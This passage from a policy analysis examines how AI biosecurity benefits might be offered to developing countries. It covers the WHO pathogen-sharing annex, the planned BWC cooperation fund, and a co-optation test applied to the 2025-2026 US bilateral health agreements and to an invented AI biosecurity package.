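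Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies without committing to share products in those emergencies. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that developing countries could not accept a duty to share while developed countries resisted access contracts and early benefits. This illustrates the acceptance condition, because developing countries would have to share pathogens in every outbreak but would be guaranteed a share of vaccines only in a pandemic.

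Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience". Indonesia, which had stopped sharing flu samples nearly twenty years earlier, said no country wants its pandemic response to depend on charity.

WHO members missed their original May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex and gave themselves another year. After two more weeks of talks in November, they reaffirmed that they aim to finish it in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators cited significant progress and planned further sessions in January, February and March.

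Countries can't sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly adopts the PABS annex, and the agreement will enter into force only after 60 ratifications. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this arrangement uncommon in international law. It has kept developing states from signing first and hoping for benefits later, but it also delays the rest of the agreement. Designers of an AI biosecurity offer should assume that PABS will deliver nothing for several years.

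### The planned BWC cooperation mechanism

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are negotiating a cooperation mechanism to match requests for Article X assistance with offers and funds, which the existing database has largely failed to do. A small Steering Group would oversee the mechanism, a larger Advisory Group would involve more of the parties, and a trust fund would hold the money.

According to CBW Events, India reminded the August 2026 session that discussion of the fund had begun with assessed contributions, which all parties must pay according to a formula, and had moved to voluntary ones in the search for consensus. Developing states had therefore already given up the more predictable kind of money. Assessed contributions are not certain either, since some BWC parties pay late, and in 2018 the parties had to create a reserve to keep meetings going. Still, a government that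 pays late has a debt that others can point to, which is not true of one that gives nothing to a voluntary fund. The parties could recover some of the lost predictability by copying the IAEA's annual target and suggested shares.

Delegates also argued over who may contribute. The Netherlands wanted the fund to accept money from donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the EU, and said it was unlikely to contribute itself if the EU was excluded. The United States opposed the wording that would allow this, while every other delegation that spoke supported it. CBW Events found the American concerns unclear and suggested they might reflect a change of policy.

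The outcome matters for AI companies and charities, which are not treaty parties either. If only parties could pay in, a company wanting to fund laboratories or model access would have to do so outside the mechanism. If companies could contribute, some governments would worry that firms were buying influence over the people who judge their products. India suggested that outside donors could join the Advisory Group but not the Steering Group. Its aim was to keep the Steering Group small, but this arrangement would also let donors explain what they can offer without deciding who gets it.

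The parties are negotiating the cooperation mechanism alongside the science and technology mechanism. In August they reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other. The pairing protects governments that care mostly about assistance, because the others can't easily get the scientific advice while postponing the fund. It also means a quarrel over donors can delay expert advice on AI.

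Some individual delegates have begun to talk about moving the work elsewhere. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) notes that the obvious alternative is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X. Governments could set up scientific advice there without balancing it with assistance. Developing states would then lose their best argument for a fund, so they have a reason not to hold out too long.

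The secretariat calculated that by the end of August delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report. They had not agreed on the trust fund. Even the agreed paragraphs are provisional, because governments can withdraw their agreement to any of them until they adopt the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

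The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of the parties follows from 14 to 16 December. Until the parties settle the terms and donors pay in, a sponsor cannot honestly offer money from the BWC fund. The sponsor could instead pay through an existing organisation and agree to move the project to the BWC fund if it opens.

### Choosing how to deliver the benefit

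A sponsor has to decide how firmly to commit itself, when to pay and through whom. The options in the table can be combined.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | Survives a change of government better than a pledge | Means little without an amount, a date and a way to enforce it |
| Voluntary pledge | A donor can start quickly and alone | The donor can stop just as quickly |
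| Payment in advance | The recipient doesn't have to trust the donor | The recipient may take the money and do nothing |
| Payment on results | The donor pays only for what works | A poor country has to find the money first |
| Treaty body | Every party has a say | One government may be able to block it |
| Separate fund | Can hold money before it is needed | Donors may want to control it |
| Contract with a company | Can set out exact duties and remedies | The company's government can override it |

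The NPT's binding wording did less than the IAEA's published targets, and the influenza framework has produced regular payments without being a treaty. A specific sum, a visible record of who has paid and an enforceable contract may therefore do more for a ministry than another general legal undertaking like Article X.

For the screening law, the sponsor could put $10 million, enough for two years of support, into a separate fund before parliament votes. If this raised the finance minister's estimate of the chance that the money would arrive from 30 to 60 percent, the promised $5 million a year would be worth $3 million a year to her, and she would accept. The fund could release the money every three months as the country hired inspectors and connected its suppliers. Smaller instalments would limit what the sponsor could lose, but the country would need the first one before it hired anyone.

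The agreement should also cover what happens if the money stops. The government will want its duties to lapse, as the Montreal Protocol's link between money and compliance might suggest. The sponsor will object that suppliers would then stop screening for dangerous orders. The two sides could agree that suppliers must keep screening, which costs each supplier fairly little, while the government may suspend the inspections and reports the sponsor had been paying for. Six months' notice would give both sides time to find another donor.

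Access to AI models needs a different arrangement, because neither a fund nor a contract can protect it from an export ban. The company could pay for a year's use in advance. If its government then blocked the service, the company could owe the developing country's universities the cash value of the lost access, payable from money already held outside the company's home country. The researchers would still lose the model, and the money might not buy anything as good, but they could spend it on a substitute. The company's lawyers should check beforehand that sanctions would not block the payment too.

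## Judging whether an offer is co-optation

Co-optation means bringing objectors into a body or a bargain to win their support without giving them more control. A sponsor can co-opt a developing state even while keeping every promise it makes. Critics could make this charge against almost any benefit offer, so a ministry or a designer needs a way to tell when it is true.

### Sharing power or only its burdens

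The idea of co-optation comes largely from the sociologist Philip Selznick. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South. He defined co-optation as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability or existence.

The agency invited farmers into local associations that helped run its fertiliser programme. The farmers took on work and responsibility but had little say over policy, which Selznick called formal co-optation. The state agricultural colleges and their allies, who could have caused the agency serious trouble, got real influence. The agency even changed its policy on land around its reservoirs to suit them. Selznick called this informal co-optation.

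A developing state could easily end up in the farmers' position. Suppose an AI company puts a Ghanaian official on an advisory board, ignores his advice about a virology filter, and then tells Ghana's scientists that their government took part. Ghana would share the blame for a filter it could not change.

### Trading privileges for support

Kruck and Zangl (2019), in *Trading privileges for support*, describe co-optation as a deal in which established powers give a rising state privileges in an international institution in return for its support of that institution. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, China contributed money that helped stabilise the International Monetary Fund and received more voting rights. Both sides must expect to gain from the deal, but the established powers usually keep their advantage. The G7 countries gave Brazil, India and China a place at the G20's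 new leaders' summits, but kept meeting as the G7.

In this account, a privilege can be a say in decisions or a material benefit, and the support can be a specific task or general loyalty. Passing a synthesis screening law is a specific task. Promising to endorse whatever thresholds a company sets is closer to general loyalty. A ministry should be much warier of such a promise because it can't know what it is agreeing to.

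Such a trade can be fair even between unequal partners, since each side gives up something the other values more. The rising state may even propose it, as India did in 2008 when it offered to accept international nuclear inspections in return for de facto recognition as a nuclear power (Kruck, 2020).

However, the theory is about states whose support the established powers badly need, and Malawi has far less to withhold than India. A government that would lose its HIV programme by refusing a deal can also "gain" from accepting very poor terms. So it isn't enough to show that both sides did better than they would have after a refusal.

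### The critics' case

Writers and organisations in developing countries, and others who take their side, object first to who sets the agenda. Okolo and Raji argue that companies based mainly in the United States and China set de facto standards for AI, while the EU's rules spread to countries with different needs and less capacity to enforce them. The African Union's own 2024 AI strategy divides the risks into environmental, system-level and structural risks, and risks to African values. NTI found that the Union's draft AI policy did not cover biosecurity. Donors who offer an AI biosecurity package can therefore expect questions about whose idea it was.

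Critics also distrust offers of seats that come without power, as Arnstein did in her ladder of participation. More recently, they have objected to the terms on which countries share health data. In Musenze's *Africa pushes back on US health deals over data, power*, Allan Maleche, who runs a Kenyan health rights group, calls health data "a strategic public asset" and warns that countries lose control over how data systems work when governments sign agreements without their legislatures' review. The Institute for Security Studies' *Trump's African health strategy falters* reports that Atilla Kisla of the Southern Africa Litigation Centre thinks access to disease surveillance and genomic data would give the US political power over the countries that supply it.

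The last complaint is about dependence. Okolo and Raji call it a form of technological colonialism when countries adopt AI systems designed for conditions elsewhere and then have to keep relying on them. For example, a health ministry that trains its staff on a donor's outbreak software may find it expensive to leave, even if the contract allows it.

### Replies to the critics

Governments bargain for themselves, as several African governments did recently when they refused or changed American terms. Calling every signatory co-opted assumes that its ministers can't judge their own interests. Critics sometimes have their own interests too. The new US health agreements, for example, send money directly to governments, which leaves less for non-governmental organisations.

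Some governments may also want AI biosecurity measures for their own reasons, as Pakistan's warning about AI and biology suggests. If a government already wanted a screening law, a donor that pays for it is hardly co-opting that government. NTI recommends that countries and regional bodies include AI-related biological risks in their own AI strategies. A strategy written before a donor makes an offer would be better evidence of whose priority the measures were.

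Refusing an offer has drawbacks too. A ministry that turns down vetted access to a model on principle may have to go without the model. But a sponsor can also create such drawbacks deliberately.

### The US health agreements

The United States announced its America First Global Health Strategy in September 2025, after dismantling USAID. Under the agreements that followed, American health funding falls over several years while the recipient's own spending rises. Kenya signed the first agreement on 4 December 2025. The United States promised it $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya was to add $850 million.

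The other agreements came quickly. Munga and Rosero (2026), in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, count 22 African signatories in four months. By October 2026, 36 countries had signed, 25 of them in Africa, and the agreements were worth more than $27.2 billion, according to EFE's *Un tribunal de Kenia levanta el bloqueo sobre un acuerdo de salud* (2026). The published value of an agreement usually includes the recipient's own money. Nigeria's agreement, for example, is valued at $5.1 billion, of which the US share is about $1.8 billion.

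The clauses on specimens caused much of the trouble. Under the U.S. Government's *Nigeria Health Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), Nigeria agrees to start sharing specimens, genetic sequences and related data on new diseases with pandemic potential, normally within five days of an American request. Zimba (2026) reports in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* that at least nine African countries have accepted a similar duty. Washington can pass the material to up to ten unnamed American organisations outside government to develop tests and treatments. The supplying country would have to pay for any resulting product, and would get it only after American needs were met and "subject to the availability of funds".

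The influenza framework and the planned PABS system at least tie access to specific contributions from manufacturers. Bass, in *First look*, finds no reciprocity in the model specimen agreement. The US has a reasonable public health argument for speed, and the agreements don't forbid countries from sharing with WHO. However, South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) argues that they effectively give the US priority.

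Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) examines seven agreements in detail. Five make specimen sharing a condition of continued funding. Six require governments to negotiate broad data-sharing arrangements but leave many details for later. All seven let US officials audit facilities, in most cases up to 5 percent of them, to check compliance with US law on abortion funding.

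Governments got different protections, according to the same assessment. Uganda's agreement treats funding cuts as a last resort after a joint review and 180 days to fix the problem. A Nigerian committee has to approve each transfer of specimens. The US promises only its "best efforts" to give Nigeria a year's notice of cuts, and to give Ethiopia, Rwanda and Mozambique 180 days.

For months, outsiders had trouble checking any of this. The State Department posted five of the agreements in March 2026 and took them down within days. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* now lists many of the texts, including some the group obtained through freedom of information requests. The group has sued the department for failing to produce records.

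### Kenya's court case

The Consumer Federation of Kenya and Senator Okiya Omtatah challenged the Kenyan agreement within days. They argued that the public had too little say and that the US could get access to patients' records. In December 2025 the High Court blocked the agreement.

The Court of Appeal lifted the block in 2026. EFE reports that the court ruled in May and published its full reasons in October, but Kenyan Digest's *Court of Appeal Lifts Block on KSh328 Billion Kenya-US Health Deal* (2026) dates the ruling to 9 October. The judges thought continued suspension would harm treatment for 1.4 million Kenyans. They did not decide whether the agreement was constitutional, and the appeal on its legality was due to be heard on 30 October.

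Kenya's government had already limited what it gave. It told Devex that it had signed no specimen-sharing agreement (*Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*). It would share data on request if its regulators approved and the data concerned US-supported work.

### Refusals, and Zambia's changes

In February 2026, Zimbabwe rejected a US offer of $367 million (Semafor, *Africa health chief says 'huge concerns' over data security in US deals*, 2026). Its spokesman complained that the country would supply "the raw materials for scientific discovery" without any assurance of getting the products. In September, the US embassy confirmed that American funding for Zimbabwe's health programmes would end that month. *A data-sharing clause derailed US-Zimbabwe health talks* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the US had been the country's largest health donor for decades.

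GhanaWeb's *Ghana rejects $109m US health aid deal over data privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Ghana turned down the deal in April and asked for a new agreement. The head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission told AP that the data access requested "went far beyond what would typically be required". Local media reported that Namibia also rejected some of the terms. In September the US and Namibian governments said Namibia would get $45 million for its HIV programme in fiscal 2027, after which the US would move to "technical cooperation". Neither government linked this to the data dispute.

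Zambia held out for ten months and got changes to a proposed health agreement with the United States. A leaked draft made the whole agreement depend on a separate deal, which the *New York Times* reported would require mining reforms. Human Rights Watch quotes a draft memo for Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to which negotiators "needed to threaten or actually withdraw assistance" to make progress. The American ambassador at the time denied that his government had tied health aid to minerals.

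The agreement that Zambia signed on 8 October 2026 does not require it to share specimens, according to its health minister. The US will provide $1.52 billion over five years and Zambia will provide $975 million (Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (2026)). Zambia also signed a data-sharing deal, which the minister said covers only the data needed to monitor the funded programmes and excludes individual patients' records, according to MyJoyOnline's *Zambia signs US health deal after disputes over data-sharing*. The minerals talks continue separately.

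Zambia's result is encouraging, but few countries seem to have done as well. Public Citizen (2026) reviewed seven signed specimen agreements and found that the governments obtained only minimal changes to the American template's terms on benefits. Critics quoted in Devex's *Will African nations lose their leverage in an America First health plan* fear that African governments lose their collective bargaining power when they negotiate alone. That may explain why the changes were minimal, although some governments may have cared more about the money.

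### Six questions

Selznick's work suggests asking who can change a bargain and who can end it, because those powers show whether control has moved. Kruck and Zangl's account requires comparing the offer with what happens if the state refuses. The critics' complaints also raise the questions of who named the problem and who holds the data. Who gains within the country matters too, since a minister may accept a deal that burdens someone else. The table applies these questions to the US agreements.

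| Question | Sign of a fair exchange | Sign of co-optation | US health agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who named the problem? | The state had already asked for help with it | The sponsor chose it | Recipients needed HIV and malaria treatment; the specimen terms came from a US template |
| Can the terms be changed? | The state's objections change its duties | Only dates and wording move | Considerably in Zambia, very little in seven specimen agreements |
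| Does existing aid continue after a refusal? | Yes, or it ends on a schedule set beforehand | It stops because the state refused | It stopped in Zimbabwe |
| Who holds the data? | The state, which approves each new use | The sponsor, which can pass it on | Washington can pass specimens and data to ten organisations |
| Who can end the deal? | Either side, and duties end with the benefits | The sponsor, while the duties continue | Washington can stop the money; specimen duties may outlast it |
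| Who inside the country gains? | The people who bear the burden | Mainly the officials who sign | Patients and health ministries gain; community groups lose funding |

Some answers matter much more than others, so they shouldn't be added up like points. The question about refusal comes first. If a state would lose aid it already depends on by refusing, its signature is very weak evidence that it likes the terms. Such a threat is closer to coercion than to co-optation, even if the rest of the agreement is worded generously.

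The US could have given Zimbabwe two years of declining support whether or not it signed, and Zimbabwe's government could then have judged the new offer on its merits. An American official could reply that no country is entitled to another's money forever, and that Washington was replacing its old programmes everywhere. This is a fair point about the long run, but people on HIV treatment can't wait while their government finds another donor.

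The question about ending the deal matters because a country's obligations may outlast its funding. Under the U.S. Government's template, both sides intend the specimen agreement to last 25 years, but funding for Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia runs for five. If a signed agreement keeps that term, a country could have to provide samples for 20 years after the funding ends. Washington also keeps a broad right to stop programmes early. According to its statement on Nigeria, in allAfrica's *Nigeria*, the president and the secretary of state can pause or end programmes that don't align with US national interests.

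On balance, the standard specimen clauses fail the test. They leave control of the material and the products with the US, and Zimbabwe's experience gives other governments a strong reason to accept them. The health funding itself should be judged separately, because it pays for treatment these countries clearly want. Zambia's final agreement looks much more like a fair exchange, though Zambia negotiated it under pressure. Kenya's agreement is harder to judge until the country's courts rule on its legality.

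### An invented AI biosecurity package

Suppose a donor government and an AI company make a four-year offer to a lower-middle-income country. They would give it $12 million for a sequencing laboratory, access to a restricted biology model for 40 people, and a seat on the company's advisory board. In return, the country would pass a law requiring synthesis screening, send its pathogen sequences to the company, and endorse the company's biology thresholds in BWC meetings.

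The sponsors wrote the draft before they consulted anyone in the country. They will change the start date but not the data clause. They can leave with 90 days' notice, but the law and the company's right to use the sequences would stay in force. The donor pays $3 million a year towards the country's malaria programme, and its ambassador has hinted that the payments will stop if the government refuses the offer.

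Suppose the government assigns no value to the places and the seat because it doubts that either will amount to much. It estimates that the screening law will cost $10 million over the four years and that losing control over its sequences will cost another $5 million. On its own, the offer is a bad one, because its costs of $15 million exceed its benefits of $12 million. But if refusing also means losing the $12 million in malaria money, accepting leaves the government with $9 million ($24 million in benefits minus $15 million in costs), while refusing leaves it with nothing. It should then accept, even though it will be $3 million worse off than if nobody had made the offer.

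The sponsors could change the package in several ways:

| Change | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| Double the laboratory money | The government gains, but the sponsors keep control of the data and the exit |
| Add a second seat on the advisory board | None, because the company can still ignore the board |
| Guarantee the malaria money whatever the answer | Large, because the government can now refuse |
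| Keep the sequences in a national laboratory that approves each use | Large, and it removes the $5 million cost |
| Let the government suspend inspections and reports if the money stops | Large, because the sponsors can no longer leave it with all the duties |
| Drop the endorsement, or give the country a vote on which harms count | Moderate, because the country no longer backs rules it can't influence |
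| Ask the country's laboratories what they need before redrafting | Moderate, and greater if the laboratories' answers change the package |

The malaria guarantee would probably make the government refuse the original package, which sponsors may find awkward. But if the sponsors also left the sequences in the country, the cost would fall to $10 million, and the government would have a reason to accept $12 million freely. Neither change requires the sponsors to spend more than they had planned. The company would lose easy access to the data, and if that was its main aim, the government should know before it signs.

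Whether the offer is co-optation would also depend on the country's history. If its science ministry had asked for help with synthesis screening a year earlier, that would largely resolve the complaint about who identified the problem, but not the one about the malaria money.

### Whether people see it as co-optation

An offer can pass this test and still look like co-optation to people in the country, or fail it without anyone complaining. To judge the offer itself, an analyst can compare the first draft with the signed text and find out what happened to states that refused. Later, records of payments and data transfers show whether the sponsor kept to the terms. Court petitions, parliamentary debates, local reporting and interviews with health workers show how people see the offer. These sources can also reveal facts about the terms, though widely believed claims may still be false.

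Zimbabwe's government, for example, publicly attributed its refusal of US funding to concerns about data sharing, fairness and sovereignty. A report carried in allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* describes documents that purportedly show the US did not seek health data and minerals in exchange for the funding. A government has reasons to present a refusal as a defence of sovereignty, and a donor has reasons to play down what it asked for. The draft agreement, which Public Citizen lists among its documents, is better evidence of the terms than either side's account.

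Other governments may also amplify the charge. Xinhua's *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (2026) describes the agreements under the headings "digital colonialism" and "Trojan horse". Xinhua is Chinese state media and China also offers AI assistance, so its wording calls for some caution. But Ghana's regulator made much the same complaint to AP about data, so the substance of the complaint doesn't depend on Xinhua.

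Secrecy makes suspicion more reasonable. The State Department took the agreements down days after posting them, which gave people who suspected a hidden minerals clause more reason to worry, and Zambia's leaked draft contained something very close to one. A hidden security purpose, like the one behind the CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan, would do even more damage. A lack of objections isn't reassuring either, because people can't object to terms they haven't seen.

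An offer can fail on procedure alone. In November 2026 Kenya's High Court ruled that the government had violated the constitution by allowing a US-backed Ebola quarantine centre without public participation, according to ABC News' *US-backed Ebola quarantine center violated constitution, Kenyan court rules* (2026). A sponsor offering good terms could lose a similar case if it negotiated only with ministers.

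A sponsor can clear up misunderstandings of an offer by publishing the text and answering questions, but if people understand the offer and still object, the sponsor has to change the terms. With the invented package, the government could publish the first draft beside the final one before parliament votes. Readers could then see that the malaria money was safe and that the sequences would stay in the country.
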